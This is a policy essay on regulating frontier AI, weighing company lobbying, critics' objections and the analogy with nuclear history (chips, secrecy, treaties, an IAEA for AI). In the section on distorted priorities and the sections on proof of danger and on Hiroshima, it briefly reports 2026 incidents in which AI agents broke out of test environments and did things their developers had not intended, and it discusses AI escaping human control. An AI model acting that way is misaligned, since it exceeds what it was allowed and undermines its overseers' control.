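Researchers at AI companies, and especially their chief executives, depend on the success of what they are warning about. Some people suspect that talk of dangerous power is a way to advertise the product. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public the same autumn Amodei called for a slowdown. Another suspicion is that complicated rules protect the firms that can afford to comply. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary on FRONTIER, warns that a shortage of approved auditors could keep new firms waiting until their money ran out. It also reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the bill.

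Another, less visible risk is regulatory capture. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Officials must therefore often get advice from the firms they might regulate. The Ethyl Corporation similarly controlled most of the research on leaded petrol.

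Unlike Ethyl, which used its control to deny the danger, AI companies have been announcing theirs. Trump found this odd and drew the opposite conclusion, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that might bankrupt them. People who take the warnings seriously can ask the same question. Coxon lost money by speaking, and the employees who supported him had more to lose than to gain. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has no company to promote, compares the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. The concern that regulation would protect incumbents also doesn't fit FRONTIER well, because its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending.

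The companies' draft bills show their interests better than their essays do. In October Anthropic was circulating a bill under which the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Officials would have to persuade a federal judge, and the bill would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

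Amodei went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises his outline, which would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Casar answered that "laws are better" than blog posts, and some safety experts thought the plan would not stop the most dangerous work.

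Most likely, many of the warnings are sincere and the lobbying still serves the firms. A chief executive can fear a catastrophe and still prefer the rule that costs his company least. Legislators should therefore have a company's advice on what the law should say checked by people it does not pay. They have more reason to trust its evidence of danger, at least when that evidence is an embarrassing security failure, because inventing it would be against the company's interest.

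### Do the warnings distort priorities?

Some researchers think even sincere warnings do harm. After the March 2023 letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that talk of hypothetical dangers distracted from present ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is better understood as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades. They fear that policies designed for superintelligence, such as restricting who may build powerful models, would concentrate power and make society less able to cope with ordinary failures.

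In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI's existential risks distract people from its immediate harms. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about existential risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern and not how legislators use their time, which is scarcer, and a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for issues such as hiring software.

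In its votes so far, Congress has not put distant problems ahead of present ones. While the bills on catastrophic risk were pending, the Speaker scheduled a bill on data centres for the House floor, and in November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance another that deals partly with their energy costs. Bills on workers, children and civil rights have also made little progress, but most had stalled before the warnings of 2026.

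Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns what happens if the warnings succeed. A licensing system like MONITOR's would give a few officials and auditors great power over who may release a model. That is reasonable if the danger is as large as Hinton and Coxon believe, but it would be a harmful response to a false alarm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The incidents of 2026 weaken the sceptics' case somewhat, because the agents did things their developers had not intended and did not notice in time. They do not settle the matter, because better security around the tests might have prevented the break-ins without limiting the models' capabilities.

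## How far does the comparison between nuclear science and AI research hold?

People on both sides of the argument over AI laws appeal to nuclear history. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Those who want limits on AI cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

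According to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model*, Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history of the Manhattan Project, to Anthropic's employees and has compared himself to Szilard. If the two situations are alike, AI researchers who want restraint will probably not get it, because governments followed the physicists' advice to build a bomb but rejected most of their advice to limit it.

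### What scholars use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 papers, reports and policy briefs that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that mentioned both AI and nuclear terms such as "arms control", then added others from their reference lists. She kept only those that were mainly about AI, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. The 43 works deal with four problems.

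| Problem | Part of nuclear history | A lesson that some works draw for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | 1938 to the early 1950s | Leaders may briefly consider radical proposals |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Threats to attack data centres might deter a bid for dominance |
| Treaties and international bodies | The IAEA and arms control | Inspectors should track chips, because software is harder to check |
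| Safety rules within a country | Nuclear power and its liability law | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set level |

Hatz found that writers used the comparison to borrow concepts, to learn from failures, and to make bold new proposals respectable by citing old ones. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined the theory of nuclear arms races with the theory of patent races, and found that investing in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND concluded from the failed Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any proposal that locks in one country's lead. Writers also cited the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to support international control of AI's key resources.

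None of these purposes requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. Hatz argues that even the differences can be useful, since it helps to know when a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, although her selection rule favoured it. A scholar who thought nuclear history irrelevant to AI would be unlikely to have based recommendations on it, and several of the critics she mentions wrote for magazines and newspapers. Using the comparison to predict what will happen to AI researchers requires a stronger argument. Someone who infers from the failure of the Franck Report that AI researchers will also fail has to show that the conditions that led to that failure exist today.

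### Who owns the work

The American government owned the atomic bomb, so physicists who wanted restraint had to persuade their own employer. In AI, by contrast, the main developers, the investment and the intellectual property are private, as Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*.

In some ways, AI researchers are better placed than the nuclear scientists were. A government usually gives up less by limiting a company than by limiting its own weapons. Congress debates AI bills in public, whereas the Franck group was arguing against a decision its members did not know about. AI researchers can also resign and speak out, as Coxon did. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder thinks private ownership strengthens the case for strict rules, because no government would let a company own a nuclear bomb, yet companies are building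 something that one of their chief executives compares to nuclear material.

The physicists Bohr and Szilard, though, had the advantage of knowing whom they had to persuade, because Roosevelt could have stopped the Manhattan Project with a single order. No single AI company can stop the others, and each can lobby against a law that would stop them.

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She finds the comparison helpful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But it is misleading about how the harm happens, because a missile kills people directly, while a released model does damage later, when people misuse it. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay that argues nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a widely usable capability.

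The difference affects when scientists should engage. Companies may be unable to recall a model once people have copied it, so a rule has to apply before release. But companies decide whether to release each new model, so AI researchers who fail to stop one release can try again with better evidence. The Franck group had about eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Can anyone prove the danger?

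Frisch and Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb was possible, and any competent physicist could check their work. When Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly could not.

AI researchers have no comparable theory. They know that models tend to improve with more computing power, but they can't calculate whether a future system would escape human control, and eminent experts disagree about it. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report comparing AI with four earlier technologies, Vermeer (2024) says descriptions of AI catastrophe are less detailed and rigorous than those of nuclear war. He doubts that speculative risks can produce a strong consensus. The break-ins of 2026 have since made some of the warnings more concrete, but officials can't use them to work out how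 likely a much larger disaster is.

The contrast partly reflects the choice of dates, since it compares today's AI research with nuclear physics after the discovery of fission, when the main scientific question was nearly settled. In 1934, Szilard was relying on a reaction that nobody had observed. Even in 1945, the warnings about restraint depended on a forecast of Soviet behavior, which physics could not provide. Röhrlich adds in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as the future of AI does to policymakers now.

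CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* instead compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, because both involve uncertain disruptions that spread from one system to another. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s relied on climate models that other scientists disputed, so their position was closer to that of AI researchers than the MAUD Committee's was.

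This difference mostly puts AI researchers at a disadvantage, because officials who dislike a warning can find a respected scientist who disagrees with it, as Truman's advisers did in June 1945.

### Does AI need a Hiroshima?

Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do. AI has had no such public demonstration, and many writers think this is why governments have done so little. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who study nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make this argument in the essay that Gibbons quotes. In *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian translation of the essay, they say the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta alarmed Washington but were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. They doubt that such incidents alone can sustain the political pressure needed for lasting oversight.

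They are probably right about the pressure, but the bombing of Hiroshima did less to bring about control than this argument suggests. Several of the works in Hatz's review contrast AI with a united international response to the bombing. But the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan within 17 months and tested its own bomb in 1949, and the IAEA did not open until 12 years after the war. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some leaders believed they could not stop it.

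The bombing of Hiroshima frightened people, but it also showed governments what they would gain by having nuclear weapons. A spectacular AI attack might have the same two effects, particularly if a military carried it out successfully. An accident in which an AI system harmed its own developer would be a better argument for restraint, because nobody would want to copy it.

Without a demonstration of harm like the atomic bombings, AI researchers have a harder time keeping the public's attention. But they are also engaging while a disaster might still be avoidable. Nobody consulted the public about the bomb before August 1945, whereas AI already faces widespread public opposition without having caused a catastrophe.

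### Chips are the uranium of AI, up to a point

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that are hard to hide. Inspectors can account for the material by weight and detect its radiation. Frontier AI needs thousands of advanced chips, which a small number of companies design and manufacture. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz discusses, argue that this makes chips easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy.

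Several proposals build on this comparison. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has suggested a scheme like the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which only states with adequate domestic AI rules could have powerful chips. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and jointly restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors verified compliance with nuclear treaties, thinks the difficulties of checking AI agreements might become manageable if governments focus on chips and start developing methods for doing so early.

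Sastry and colleagues also point out limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can make as many copies as they like, which is not possible with a stolen bomb. Running a copy also takes far less computing power than training the original. Controlling chips may therefore slow the creation of new models without stopping the spread of existing ones.

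Even uranium proved hard to monopolise. Groves tried to buy up the world's supply during the war, but the Soviet Union found enough ore in central Europe and on its own territory. A monopoly on chips may not last either, especially if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer of them.

Vermeer's comparison helps to show what would change if they did.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
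|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical items to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer's entries for genetic engineering describe the field around the time of Asilomar. Frontier AI in 2026 fits the nuclear column best, if one accepts that its risks are serious. If people could build equally dangerous models on ordinary computers, AI would look much more like encryption, and Vermeer warns that aggressive controls might do more harm than good. In that case, he would follow the example of genetic engineering and have researchers and public bodies agree on norms.

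For now, the nuclear comparison helps AI researchers most when it comes to chips. Researchers can offer officials a rule on chips that inspectors could partly enforce, as NIH enforced the biologists' rules through its grants.

### How long can anyone keep a secret?

The physicists' self-censorship of 1940 may have misled the Germans about carbon, but the Manhattan Project's much stricter security did not keep out Soviet spies. According to Hatz, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this in 2022 that ideas about AI would leak about as fast as nuclear secrets did in the 1940s, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. He was responding to a proposal to leave most work on AI safety until shortly before someone builds a very powerful system, when researchers will know what it looks like. Under that plan, the leading team would need to keep its methods secret while it made the system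 safe. Ord argued that rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety research.

Ord's argument is probably stronger for AI than for the bomb. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up despite its spies, because it had to build reactors and factories. A rival AI company that already has the chips could use a stolen method much sooner.

Encryption, which Vermeer describes in detail, may be a better precedent for controlling software. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government matter. University researchers then invented public key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. An NSA employee then warned that a conference might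 break the law on exporting weapons, and Congress held hearings.

In 1979 the NSA tried talking to the researchers publicly, and the two sides came to agree that some security review of research was legitimate, within limits. Officials started this engagement, and it worked for a while.

The agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops began to need encryption. The government kept restricting exports of strong encryption, and companies felt excluded from the decisions. American firms lost sales to foreign ones, while determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway. In a 1996 report, the National Research Council concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and within a few years the government had dropped most of the controls. The weak encryption that companies had built for export left security flaws that lasted for decades.

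The encryption agreement failed when companies had commercial customers, as AI companies already do. Vermeer advises against any policy that depends mainly on stopping the spread of software or model weights. Withholding results, which gave physicists their one success at restraint before Hiroshima, is therefore a poor model for AI. But weaker secrecy also helps researchers who want to engage with regulators. Unlike the Franck group, which could not publish its report, they can publish their evidence, and legislators can ask someone else to check it.

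### A technology with thousands of uses

In 1945 the main use for enriched uranium was in bombs. Nuclear power and medicine came later, and governments controlled the materials for both. People use AI, often the same models, in medicine, banking, software, schools and armies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this difference makes the analogy a flawed basis for policy. It adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even one crude bomb changes how other states treat it. The strategic value of AI grows by degrees, so it is much less clear where a treaty should draw the line.

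Röhrlich questions half of this contrast. In her account, no obvious line ever separated peaceful nuclear technology from the dangerous kind, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons began with a dispute about where to draw it. Diplomats and engineers had to negotiate the line, and states adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. Lines for AI could be negotiated in the same way. California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have already drawn some by setting thresholds for computing power and developers' revenue.

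AI's many uses make engagement harder, because each use adds people who would lose from a broad rule. Scientists can reduce this opposition by asking for limits on only a few frontier models. Those limits would not address harms from ordinary models, which critics such as Gebru and Bender consider more urgent.

### Do they profit, and are they in a race?

Amodei's comparison of himself to Szilard is inexact. Some of the Manhattan Project's physicists held patents, but none ran a company that sold atomic bombs, whereas the people who warn about AI often own shares in the firms that build it. Szilard also had to ask governments for money and then for restraint, while Amodei can delay his own company's next model and says he has done so. Oppenheimer may be the closer match, since he directed the work, advised the government on how to use the bomb, and later proposed a way to control it.

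AI researchers can show they are sincere by making a sacrifice, which was harder for physicists on a government salary in wartime. For example, a company would persuade more sceptics by pausing the training of its best model for a year than by publishing another essay.

People also build things they fear because they believe they are in a race. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes how Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later turned against nuclear weapons, each believed they were in a race that turned out to be largely imaginary. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that it would take three to four years. That was months before the American government committed to producing bombs. In the late 1950s, Ellsberg and his colleagues feared that the Soviet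 Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful.

The present race is less imaginary, at least between companies, because they can test one another's released models to see how close their rivals are. Kluth explains in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that each company would be safer if all of them slowed down, but they find it hard to stop because each must assume that another might cheat. Garrison Lovely argues, in a book excerpt that AI Frontiers published, that stopping the race is possible and that business interests are the obstacle.

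Governments are less certain about the race between countries. American officials know roughly how good China's public models are, but not what its government would do if American companies slowed down. Belfield's warning applies well here, because scientists who tell officials that a rival is ahead may bring about the race they fear, as the well-meaning Hungarian physicists helped to do. Scientists should say how strong their evidence is, and officials should keep checking it after the work begins, since Groves's project continued long after its original reason had gone.

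### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have both proposed an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. Supporters say it could set safety standards, inspect large data centres and help poorer countries share the benefits. Vermeer thinks it might work if AI proves very dangerous, needs scarce equipment, and all the main powers agree on the risk. It could then assure other countries that they would benefit without building frontier models themselves. Critics reply that software is harder to track than uranium, that AI changes faster than an international agency can, and that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules. Panda and LaRoche add that pressure from the superpowers, high costs and changes of government often did more than inspectors to keep countries from getting the bomb, and that India, Israel, North Korea and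 Pakistan got it anyway. Another weakness of the IAEA model matters more for AI than for nuclear power. Panda (2026) explains in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, while rival powers use separate treaties to check each other's weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the inspections that other members must. A copy of this system would monitor most countries closely but largely exempt the United States and China, which build the most capable models. An agency could still help set standards and count chips, but those two governments would need their own agreement first.

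### Which lessons about engagement survive

In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas compared the control of nuclear weapons with that of military AI and argued that organised communities of experts can bring about arms control. The main precedent is the ABM Treaty. He also argued that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when states want it. Both arguments depend more on how governments come to understand a new danger than on the properties of uranium, so they should apply to AI. However, AI experts will find it harder to form such a community because they disagree about the danger and many work for competing companies.

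Panda, writing with James McKeon, a colleague from nuclear policy, advises AI specialists to prepare technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. He observes that the main obstacles to checking compliance with nuclear agreements were political. Politics can change quickly, and governments then use whatever technical work is ready, as they used physicists' work on detecting nuclear tests for the 1963 test ban. AI researchers could similarly develop ways to count chips or check what a data centre is running.

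American and Chinese researchers could also meet, as the scientists at Pugwash did, though they may be able to share less. Jeffrey Ding, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that simple information passed fairly easily, but complex systems required close cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked revealing its secrets. Researchers might therefore start with methods for testing models or reporting accidents, which reveal little about how to build better models.

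Other lessons from nuclear science apply less well to AI. AI researchers cannot expect to control their field by withholding papers, because companies have their own results and strong reasons to use them. Researchers also have less to gain than Szilard did from reaching a president, because no president controls all AI development. They should also be wary of Burja and Lerangis's pessimistic conclusion that only decision-makers matter. It rests largely on a wartime government's refusal to limit its own weapon, whereas most AI laws restrict someone other than the government.

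All of these inferences come from a single technology, a limitation that Ord, Zaidi and Dafoe each caution about in their own work. The lesson also depends on the period studied. Hatz notes that early studies concentrated on the 1940s and recent ones on later treaties and regulation. She suggests that AI may change faster than scholars can settle on the right comparison.

LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The physicists' record supports putting domestic law first, since the United States passed its atomic energy law 17 years before the first treaty to limit nuclear tests.
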